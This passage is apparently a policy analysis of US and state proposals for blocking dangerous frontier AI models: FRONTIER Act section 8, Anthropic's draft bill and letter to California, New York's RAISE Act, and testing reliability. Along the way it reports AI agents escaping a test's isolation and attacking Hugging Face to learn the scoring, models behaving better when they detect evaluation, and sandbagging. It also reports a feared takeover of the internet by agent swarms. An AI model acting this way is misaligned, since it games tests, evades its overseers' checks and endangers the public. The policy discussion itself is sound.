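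The Secretary starts with a provisional order, which requires only a "preliminary determination" of imminent risk. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip both by explaining in writing why there is no time for them. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days.

To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding of the facts and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but must make a new finding each time.

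Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order against Heron on 1 March. Larch has until 11 March to request a hearing within the Commerce Department. If it waits until the last day, the department must decide by 10 April, and the provisional order lapses on 15 April. A final order issued on 15 April could run until 14 July. Larch could shorten the provisional order slightly by requesting a hearing at once, because the order also lapses seven days after the hearing decision.

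Some of the procedural protections are weaker than they look. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making a final finding, but only if the department has published methods for doing so. The department can therefore avoid the requirement by not publishing any. The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary, the government's main AI safety official, but can ignore the advice. Under this rule, Howard Lutnick, who sent the June letters to Anthropic, could have overruled that official.

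The section is better on remedies, and few laws explain as clearly how a blocked model can return to use. An order can be narrow. For example, it can bar only unvetted users, or apply only until Larch repairs a particular bypass. It must state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once Larch meets them. Larch can apply to have the order lifted and get an answer within 14 days.

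Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. An order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. In most cases, it would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded Heron's weights.

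### What a court may review

Except for certain constitutional claims, no court may review a provisional order until a final order has replaced it. Until then, Larch's only other recourse is the hearing, before an officer whom the Secretary can choose. The Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and must give Larch all the information behind the order. The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence". It also makes no exception for classified evidence, though officials would certainly ask Congress to add one.

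Once the order is final, Larch can sue in the federal district court in Washington. The judge must set a schedule within ten days, but the order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. The judge may overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, so Larch can't win just by showing that Heron was probably safe.

Most challenges do not reach a judge unless the Secretary issues a final order. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, so under section 8 it could have remained provisional throughout. The government would have had to give Anthropic its reasons, and to send Congress a copy within three days. That would have been a real improvement on the letter Lutnick sent, but Anthropic would still have had no ordinary right to have a judge review the order.

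The bill also tries to prevent another order based on export law. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could go straight to court over any other action taken for that reason. But officials could avoid this limit by giving a different reason. In June Lutnick cited the risk of exports to foreign military intelligence services, and he could do so again. The government would then face fewer restrictions when it alleged a smaller danger, which can't be what the sponsors intended.

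The constitutional exception covers claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's "structure or authority" under the act, violates the Constitution. Larch could therefore argue immediately that Congress may not authorise suspensions without a judge, or that it gave the Secretary too much power. It is less clear whether Larch could immediately argue that the Secretary had suspended Heron to punish the company for criticising the government, because that argument challenges one order, and the law behind the order might be valid.

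Anthropic made this kind of retaliation claim against the Pentagon, and it is the protection a company out of favour with the government would most need. Courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims entirely unless Congress says so very clearly. A judge might therefore hear Larch's claim, particularly if the provisional order was about to lapse without a final one. The sponsors could avoid the argument by exempting all constitutional claims.

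### The free-speech objection

An order not to publish a model might be a prior restraint, meaning a government order that stops speech in advance. American courts are more hostile to prior restraints than to punishing speech afterwards. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government said publication would harm national security.

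A developer would first have to show that a model is speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use code to exchange ideas. A developer could make the same argument about model weights, which researchers study and modify. It could also argue that a model's answers are words and that people have a right to read them.

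The government would reply that it is concerned with what a model does. People download weights to run them, and hardly anyone reads them for a message. The judges in *Junger* accepted that code's function matters, and called for a less demanding test than the one for ordinary censorship. Even a true prior restraint can be lawful if the danger is great enough. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after others published similar information.

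The objection is much stronger for open-weight models than for hosted ones. If Larch runs Heron on its own computers, a suspension interrupts a service, and Larch can still publish whatever it likes about the model. If Larch wants to publish the weights, the order stops a publication. Section 8 is therefore on its weakest constitutional ground with open-weight models, which is also where the government would need it most, because a block is useless once the weights are published.

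The lack of early court review could decide the question. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court promptly and prove its case, and allowed only a brief restraint before the judge ruled. If that rule applies to model weights, 45 days without court review would be hard to defend.

### The due-process objection

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take away property without due process, which usually means notice and a hearing beforehand. A suspended model is worth a great deal of money, but section 8 sometimes allows the department that ordered the suspension to hold the hearing afterwards. The conservative newsletter amuse on X argues that an order to stop development would put a small company out of business, because investors and engineers would leave before the case was over.

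Courts have long accepted that in an emergency the government can act first and hold a hearing afterward. In 1981, in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining*, the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors shut down dangerous surface mines immediately. A model that could help cause mass deaths is at least as good a reason to act first. Section 8 also entitles the developer to the government's evidence, puts the burden of proof on the Secretary, and forbids a second provisional order on the same facts.

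But the mining law also gave mine owners a decision on temporary relief within five days, and Larch might wait 30 days for its hearing decision. The bill would be much safer if a judge reviewed every provisional order within a week or two. This would answer most of both objections with little added risk to the public, because the order could stay in force during the review.

### Who should examine the models

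Under the bill, private evaluators examine the largest developers and the government decides whether to stop a model. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who co-chairs House work on AI, prefers mandatory review by the government itself. He has said third-party audits alone aren't enough, according to amuse on X, relaying Washington Examiner reporting. Senators had already proposed government review, through an AI Safety Review Office, in a bill before Congress in 2024.

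Another possibility is an industry body under government supervision, sometimes called a "FINRA for AI". The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. The firms fund it, and it writes rules for them, inspects them and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it.

An agency has access to classified intelligence about what attackers are trying to do, which private bodies would struggle to match. The Commerce Department's testing centre also has experience with unreleased models whose safeguards developers have removed. Licensed evaluators could pay higher salaries and specialise, and the bill lets them subcontract parts of an assessment to experts. An industry body would probably know the technology best because its members build it, but they would also be judging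 their own working methods.

None of the three has enough capacity today. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the testing centre until 2029, ten times its present allocation, though Congress would still have had to provide the money. Private evaluators are scarce too, and the bill orders the Government Accountability Office to study each year whether there are enough of them. They wouldn't have many clients, though. If five companies were in the top tier, the law would require at least ten reports a year. An industry body would have to start from nothing.

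An agency is independent of the companies but not of the president, and the June order and the Pentagon dispute show why that matters. Licensed evaluators have the opposite problem, because the developer chooses and pays them. The bill requires rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding, but it doesn't adopt Anthropic's suggestion to assign evaluators at random or pay them from a common fund. Every member of an industry body would pay into a common fund, but the body still looks like the least independent of the three, because the handful of companies it would mainly oversee would provide nearly all of its money.

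Mandatory agency review carries the greatest risk of delay if a release has to wait for the result. The newsletter warns of similar delays from private evaluators, comparing them to bridge inspectors when only three firms are qualified and each appointment takes nine months. The comparison is misleading because a bridge can't open without its inspection, while the FRONTIER Act lets a developer release a model without its evaluator's approval. A shortage of evaluators would make the reports late, and dangerous models might be released unexamined, which is a serious problem, though more for safety than for business.

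An industry body could move quickly on routine rules but probably not on emergencies. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled provisionally that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision. A private AI body would likely face the same limit if it tried to take a model off the market.

Licensed evaluators are the best choice for routine assessment, provided that someone other than the developer assigns and pays them. Government testers should be able to check the evaluators' work using evidence that private bodies can't see. An industry body would add little. Congress could copy its common fund without giving the companies control over the rules.

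### OpenAI's changes of position

OpenAI now supports part of this system, after changing its mind twice. In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke those licences. The next year, the company opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should handle such matters. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for the American lead in AI.

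On 9 September 2026 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for binding federal rules. He wrote that AI that speeds up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments", according to an AFP report in The Standard. OpenAI asked Congress to act before it adjourned in December. OpenAI also endorsed four Californian bills, including some it had lobbied against.

Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability and were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world. METR, which investigated, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

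The break-in would have been a good reason for OpenAI to change its mind, because OpenAI had not intended it and its precautions had failed to prevent it. Two of Lehane's requests, tougher cybersecurity requirements and mandatory reporting of serious incidents, also fit what had gone wrong. The incident was probably not the only cause. Anthropic and other companies had disclosed escapes of their own, and an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a widely read warning. OpenAI also had reason to want a say in rules that Congress seemed increasingly likely to write.

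The other requests that AFP lists are for common testing standards and independent assessment of frontier models, and it lists no request for a power to block a model. The change in September is therefore smaller than it first appears. In 2023 OpenAI wanted an agency that could refuse or withdraw permission, while in 2026 it asked for tests, assessments and reports, after which a company could apparently still release its model.

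OpenAI's lobbyists were also backing provisions of the FRONTIER Act by mid-September, according to the same Washington Examiner reporting, but the newspaper didn't specify which provisions. They were most likely independent assessment and incident reporting, since both are in Lehane's statement and in the bill. There is no public evidence that OpenAI lobbied for section 8.

Lehane's statements give some reason to doubt that it would. He said federal rules should not restrict open models, but section 8 would let the Secretary stop a developer from publishing a model's weights. He also wanted rules based on what models can do rather than on company size, but the bill's tiers depend on computing power, revenue and spending.

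On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay calling for shared limits on AI capability, to be raised only as developers prove that their safeguards work. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that they named no government role and no means of enforcement, whereas Amodei asked the same day for an agency able to stop a model. Both companies support binding rules, but by December only Anthropic had clearly asked for government power to block models.

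### State laws and section 9

OpenAI's support for Californian bills was a change, because the company had wanted Congress, not the states, to set the rules. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would have given OpenAI much of what it wanted by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. States could still have applied general laws, protected children, regulated how businesses use AI, and decided what their own agencies buy.

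The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law. The wording could cause trouble, since a state might argue that obligations already in force are not "new". The clause also may not cover a law like SB 1047, which would have let a state ask a court to stop a dangerous release. The bill bars states from requiring outside approval before release, but it does not mention a simple prohibition that a court enforces.

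Industry argues that a single national standard would spare companies the expense of complying with many state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. It claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. States reply that they acted while Congress did not. The Senate sided with them in July 2025, voting 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

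Trahan's November revisions would change section 9 to "floor preemption", so that state laws more protective than the federal one remain in force. Anthropic also opposes displacing strong state laws with a weak federal one. Floor preemption makes the bill much less attractive to companies that wanted a single set of national rules. It may also lose the bill Republican votes, since Obernolte and other supporters had presented uniform rules as one of its main benefits.

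### Prospects in Congress

The House referred the bill to two committees when it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by 9 September. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the pieces of the June package could be combined for a vote in December. Trahan had still not released the text of her revisions by the end of November, which made a December vote on them unlikely.

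If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, so Trahan will be in the majority and Obernolte in the minority. Rebecca Kern, a journalist quoted by Broadband Breakfast, thinks Democrats could demand stronger safeguards instead of accepting this year's compromises.

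Some Democrats already want more than the FRONTIER Act. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a plan much closer to licensing, under which AI companies would obtain federal charters, renewable every ten years. Government facilities would test high-risk systems before release, and inspectors could order emergency shutdowns.

It is not yet clear who would write the new bill. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own authority.

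Democrats can't pass such a law alone, despite their majority. They have 56 seats in the Senate, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. President Trump could then veto the bill. Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity* that this favours lighter rules, because the administration wants light-touch regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. With 259 Democrats in the House, that would require about 31 Republicans there and 11 in the Senate, assuming every member voted and every Democrat supported the override.

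Republican support is possible, since three of the bill's six listed sponsors are Republicans, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds interest in both parties in rules for frontier models. Trump's position is harder to predict. His June order ruled out using its testing scheme as a basis for mandatory licensing, as Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes, but section 8 of the bill requires no approval before release and would give the emergency power to his own Commerce Secretary. It would also require deadlines, written reasons and eventually review by a judge. His administration took two models offline in June without any of these constraints, and if he is content with that freedom, he has little reason to sign a bill that limits it.

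## Anthropic's draft bill and its letter to California: the harm threshold and the courts

While the FRONTIER Act waited in committee, Anthropic was showing members of Congress its own draft bill. Politico obtained the confidential draft and described it on 16 October 2026. Officials could block a model "only if it poses a foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to the Politico passage quoted in Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

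Anthropic confirmed the draft and told Reuters that it represents the proposals in the June framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. But the framework required only a "significant" risk, while the draft reportedly adds "imminent", which moves Anthropic back towards the stricter test it favoured in 2024. The reported list of dangers omits automated research, the fourth danger in the framework. It also omits chemical and nuclear weapons, which SB 53 covers, although Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the proposal mirrors California's wording.

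### Who would make the finding

Independent evaluators would periodically assess each developer and its models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department. Officials would then decide whether to go to court, and a federal judge in Washington would decide whether to suspend the model. *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model* (Wilkins, 2026) says the evaluator would make the decision, but in the process it describes, the evaluator only reports and the judge decides.

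It is less clear whether Commerce could sue without an evaluator's finding. According to CNA's summary, the department would go to court after "determining risk", which suggests that it could. Such a power would abandon the framework's limits on the department's discretion, but it would let the government act when both the developer and the evaluator were wrong.

None of the press accounts gives a minimum probability. A disaster could be called "foreseeable" whether its chance was one in two or one in a thousand, so a judge would have to decide how likely a disaster must be to count.

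Wilkins's article criticizes the scheme for leaving AI companies a lot of discretion. They would have to establish safety frameworks and publish reports on new models, but they could release a model on schedule unless a judge had already blocked the release. They could also pay their evaluators directly, provided the fee did not depend on the result. Even with that condition, an evaluator may still have a reason to please the company if it wants next year's contract.

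Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other leading developers had. He still considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The larger difference between the two bills is that section 8 of the FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a model first and defend the order later. Their casualty figures are similar.

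### The letter to Governor Newsom

Anthropic made a similar request to California in a letter dated 15 October, the day before Politico's story about the draft. Governor Newsom had asked state agencies in September to recommend new safety rules, including a "kill switch" for emergencies. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) pointed out that some of these ideas came from SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

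Anthropic wrote that when a review finds a serious risk, the government "should be able to ask a court to block" the model, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. Under the proposal described in Infobae's *Anthropic pidió a California que los tribunales puedan suspender modelos de IA* (2026), evaluators would report risks to the state's Attorney General. An Attorney General who concluded that a company's models posed an imminent risk of catastrophic harm could ask a judge to suspend their use, including inside the company, or their further development.

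The letter is stricter about evaluators than Anthropic's federal draft and asks for a safeguard that the draft apparently left out. Developers would pay into a state-run fund instead of paying evaluators directly. Officials would rate evaluators and could assign them by lottery, as in the June framework, or require a developer to use a highly rated one. Evaluators would get access comparable to what banks give their outside auditors, with limits on sensitive customer data and on technical details unrelated to risk.

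Reports differ about Anthropic's view of kill switches. An early Reuters story, published by CNA, said the company opposed a requirement to build them. A later version, Rozen's *Anthropic fait savoir au gouverneur de Californie que les tribunaux devraient pouvoir*, reported only that the company thought such a requirement could give officials a false sense of security. Infobae's account, which supports the later version, says Anthropic wrote that every frontier developer should be able to stop its models quickly, but that withdrawing a whole model makes sense only in extreme situations.

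Anthropic would rather have companies disable one misbehaving AI agent, meaning a copy of the model working on a task by itself, or cut off one customer. It compares this to a circuit breaker, which cuts the power only where the fault is. This approach is better when the problem is limited to one agent or customer. If one customer is using Heron to attack a bank, Larch can close that account without disturbing hospitals and other customers. But closing accounts one at a time won't help if a researcher publishes a bypass that works for everyone, and it wouldn't help much with an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents took part.

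In July, WIRED reported that Anthropic thought only the federal government should be able to block a model. Cesar Fernandez, who runs the company's relations with state and local governments, told the magazine that states should go beyond disclosure laws, and he called the question of blocking models an evolving conversation. By October, Anthropic supported letting a state do so.

The two positions are compatible if the state power is a fallback. CNA notes that in June Anthropic wanted states to stay free to make their own laws until there was a strong federal one. Congress had still passed nothing. Anthropic may also have thought that California was likely to create some kind of shutdown power, which would have been a good reason to ask for one exercised through a court. OpenAI sent Newsom its own letter on 20 October, supporting shutdown controls and independent auditors. Infobae, citing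 Politico, says the letter did not propose letting a government block a model.

Newsom's panel of four experts went further than either company. In its report of 18 November, the panel recommended letting state officials order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the power as applying when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. The panel also recommended licensing auditors and cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

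Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with legislators on "real shutdown authority". Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged by the report's progress on issues like independent evaluation. In the statement CalMatters quotes, he does not mention the shutdown power, which does not include the court hearing Anthropic had asked for.

### New York's abandoned release ban

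New York's legislature had already passed a bill that included a power to block releases. The 2025 text of the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk ...". The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

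Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. The ban also covered a developer's own use of a model, except for training, testing and legal compliance. It applied to some smaller models that a developer had trained on a frontier model's outputs, which might be dangerous despite costing far less to train.

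Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the amendments, which removed the ban, on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the earlier article and replaced it with a new one.

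The amendments also lowered New York's casualty threshold from 100 people to "more than 50", matching California, at the same time when the law lost its power to stop a release. The casualty figure alone is a poor measure of how strict a law is, because strictness also depends on what happens when a model crosses the threshold.

### A forecast, not a measurement

A laboratory test can show how often Heron gives forbidden help, but not that Heron threatens more than 50 people, because that depends on what strangers later do with the model.

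Suppose officials expect 20 serious attackers to try Heron over the next year. They think half will get past its safeguards, and one in 100 of those will make and release a virus they could not have made without Heron. That comes to about a 10 per cent chance of an attack. If the last figure is one in 1,000 instead, the chance is about 1 per cent, even though Heron's test results would be the same.

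Forecasters usually improve by comparing their predictions with what happened, but here they have almost nothing to compare them with. Developers disclosed many incidents in 2026, but Baker Botts found that none had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. As a result, nobody knows how often a bad test result would be followed by a disaster.

The wording of the trigger cannot remove this uncertainty. In June, Anthropic used the phrase "materially contribute" to describe the link between a model and the harm, and its October draft adds figures for the size of the harm. A judge would still have to decide what attackers could have done with textbooks or another company's model.

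### What a failed test would mean

Even a good test can be wrong about most of the models it flags. If 2 per cent of 1,000 new models are dangerous, a test that catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones would flag 18 dangerous models and 98 safe ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Safe | 98 | 882 | 980 |
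| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 flagged models, or about 16 per cent, are dangerous, so an official who treats a flag as proof will be wrong about five times out of six. The test is still useful, since a flagged model is about eight times as likely to be dangerous as one picked at random.

Whether to block a flagged model depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a dangerous model, released without repairs, has a one-in-ten chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, so its expected harm is $1 billion. A flagged model has a 16 per cent chance of being dangerous, so its expected harm is about $155 million. If a three-month block is long enough to repair the fault and costs the developer and its customers $40 million a month, the total cost is $120 million. The block is narrowly worth it at that cost, but not if the delay costs $100 million a month.

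The size of the disaster affects how long a delay is justified far more. For a pandemic that costs $1 trillion, the expected harm from a flagged model is about $15.5 billion, which would justify almost any delay. For a disaster that costs $1 billion, roughly the minimum in Anthropic's draft, the expected harm is about $15.5 million, which would justify a delay of less than two weeks. If a legal trigger states the size of the harm but not its probability, a judge has only one of the two numbers needed to calculate the expected harm.

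A second test would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. It would again flag about 16 of the 18 dangerous models but only about 10 of the 98 safe ones, so about 62 per cent of the models that failed both tests would be dangerous. This is a good argument for a short block after one bad result and a longer one only if a second evaluator agrees. The benefit shrinks if both evaluators use the same methods or rely on the same evidence from the developer.

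The 2 per cent is the least certain number in the example, because nobody knows the real share of dangerous models. If it were 20 per cent, a model flagged once would have a 69 per cent chance of being dangerous. Officials might therefore be right to react more strongly to the same test result as models become more capable, but companies would have reason to suspect them of changing the rules.

### How far to trust the tests

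The error rates in the example are also invented, and real tests for catastrophic risk don't have reliable error rates. In its review of OpenAI's federal plan, the Institute for Security and Technology objected that the plan's evaluations of severe risks rely on methods that "do not yet exist". A developer can measure how often a safeguard fails only for the attacks its testers try, and a real attacker may think of a better one.

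Models can also behave differently when they detect a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models about 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 at telling them apart, and human participants scored 0.92. More capable models may well have closed that gap since.

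Later in 2025, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, and the rate of such behaviour in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the model also reasoned more often that it was being tested. When the researchers altered that reasoning, they found that the model behaved better when it believed it was in a test, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

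Deception makes both a pass and a failure weaker evidence. Suppose, in the example, that dangerous models often recognise the test and behave well, so that it catches only half of them. It now flags 10 dangerous models along with the same 98 safe ones, so a flagged model has only a 9 per cent chance of being dangerous. Ten dangerous models also pass, instead of two.

This is a bigger problem for some dangers than for others. Testers can find out whether a model would escape its developer's control only by seeing what it does when it can't tell that anyone is checking. They can find out whether it can help make a virus by removing its safeguards and asking. However, *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that models can also hide dangerous knowledge when instructed to, while still doing well on other tests.

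Pressure on evaluators can distort results too. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that the companies keep working with them. That pressure would make evaluators miss dangerous models more often, and better tests would not remove it. Newsom's panel suggested that the state consider assigning evaluators, which would help reduce that pressure.

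### Whether the threshold is too high

Critics of Anthropic's draft focused on its figures. Mother Jones called the threshold alarming because the government could do nothing about a model likely to kill only a few people. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) joked that $999 million in damage and 49 deaths apparently aren't a problem. Mother Jones also objected that the draft wouldn't cover AI-powered fraud, no matter how large the losses.

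Any numerical threshold excludes harms that fall just short of it, and forecasts of this kind are much too rough to distinguish 49 deaths from 51. The figures are also fairly low for a catastrophe. Serious injuries count, so one successful attack on a city's water supply could pass the threshold of 50. Fraud is a real harm, but prosecutors and regulators can pursue the people who commit it, and blocking a model for everyone would be an odd way to prevent it.

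The argument for a high threshold is that a low one would let officials block almost any model. According to Reuters, the AI Kill Switch Act, which House members proposed in July, would let officials order the shutdown of models that put human life or the economy at risk. A broad reading of that standard could include a model that sometimes gives bad medical advice. An administration that disliked one company could find such a risk in its model and ignore the same risk in a rival's. Anthropic had particular reason to worry about this after June, when the public evidence against its models consisted of a few software flaws.

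Critics have a much stronger case against the word "imminent" than against the figures. Before Heron's release, no attacker has the model. Someone would have to get access, bypass the safeguards and then spend months in a laboratory. If "imminent" means that the harm must be days away, Commerce could hardly ever block a biological danger before release, when a block works best, and with an open-weight model the government would have to wait until it was too late.

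Congress could fix this by defining an imminent risk as one that officials may have no later chance to prevent. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model would then qualify, even if an attack was a year away. A hosted model would qualify less easily, because its developer can still switch it off.

The critics are also right that the draft, as reported, gives the government very little below the threshold. CalMatters reports a similar complaint about SB 53, which requires companies to report only incidents that involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. Advocates want the law to cover the recent break-ins by AI agents as well. That would be sensible, because an unnecessary report wastes only a few days of someone's time and does far less harm than an unnecessary block, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

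The same reasoning supports a lower threshold for the narrow steps in Anthropic's letter. A judge or an agency could order a company to cut off one customer or repair one safeguard on fairly weak evidence, and apply the 50-person test only to withdrawing a whole model. Anthropic argues that narrow steps usually work better, but accounts of its letter describe them as steps companies take themselves.

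### Court orders and agency orders

The proposals differ at least as much over who decides as over how much harm is enough. The Senate draft in the table is a bipartisan bill under discussion in September. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* attributes it to Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz.

| Proposal | Who can stop a model | When a judge hears the case |
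|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Before the model stops |
| Anthropic's letter to California | Judge, at the Attorney General's request | Before |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | Judge, at the Attorney General's request | Before |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Commerce Secretary | Usually only after a final order |
| Senate draft | Federal government | Afterwards, if the company sues |
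| Newsom's panel | State officials | Not clear from published summaries |

Speed is the usual argument for agency orders, and Commerce took Anthropic's models offline in one evening by letter. A federal judge can also act within hours by issuing a temporary restraining order, without hearing the other side if the danger is urgent enough. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for good reason. If Commerce had needed a court order in June, it would have had to defend its case within weeks, and Anthropic could have replied that eight other models could reproduce the demonstration.

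The longer delay in Anthropic's draft comes before the case reaches a judge. An evaluator has to finish a periodic assessment and then has three days to report it, after which officials have to prepare a lawsuit. If Commerce can sue only after an evaluator's report, a danger that appears just after one assessment could go unaddressed until the next.

Agencies have more expertise than courts. Commerce's testing centre has examined dozens of models, while judges hear cases of every kind. Judges do decide technical cases, with help from experts on both sides and sometimes one appointed by the court, and sending every case to the same court in Washington would let its judges gain experience. The harder problem is the standard of proof. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court held that anyone seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is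 likely, not just possible. A flagged model in the example has about a 1.6 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Commerce could easily lose under the ordinary standard, even where a block would do more good than harm, so Congress would need to write a different standard into the law.

Secret evidence is awkward for both. The government may know from intelligence that a group is trying to use Heron, and an open hearing would warn that group. The evidence might also include a working bypass, which a public court file would spread. Judges can close a hearing and seal the file. They can also read classified material in private, but then Larch can't respond to it. An agency can keep this evidence secret more easily, as Commerce did in June.

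Courts are better at preventing abuse because Commerce would have to persuade a judge outside the administration before a model went offline. Retaliation is also harder to disguise when the judge can ask why a rival's model is still on sale. Anthropic's draft would forbid every other federal agency and officer from suspending a model. But Commerce itself issued the June order, so the bill would need to state just as plainly that Commerce may not use export law to bypass the court.

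Requiring a court order protects companies from an overeager government, but no judge will see the evidence if Commerce never files a lawsuit. Mother Jones raises this worry about an administration that it considers friendly to the industry and that prefers self-regulation. A state Attorney General with the power in Anthropic's letter could bring a case that Commerce had refused to bring, and would still have to convince a judge. Reserving the power for the federal government, as Anthropic preferred in July, would rule out such state cases. A court order is the better choice in most cases, with a short agency order available only when a judge can't act in time.

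## Extending the power to training and internal use

Most proposals for a blocking power treat a model's release as the main checkpoint. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that release is the wrong checkpoint because companies rush their pre-launch tests under commercial pressure, and because someone can misuse or steal an unreleased model. She wants regular assessments of each company instead, for instance every quarter.

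Several events of 2026 support her. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a test, so a power over releases could not have prevented the attack. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that in late November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Experts said the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but the models had this ability before any official could have objected to their release. A power over releases also would not apply to a company that uses its strongest model only internally.

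California's SB 53 comes closest to Toner's schedule. It calls for a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, but developers write the summaries themselves. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary halt a model's development or internal use, but only in an emergency. With quarterly checks, a company could also train a model and start using it between two assessments. Amodei would prevent this by requiring an assessment whenever training or internal use begins.

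### Amodei's two essays

Amodei first called for slower development on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with a similar level of misalignment could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

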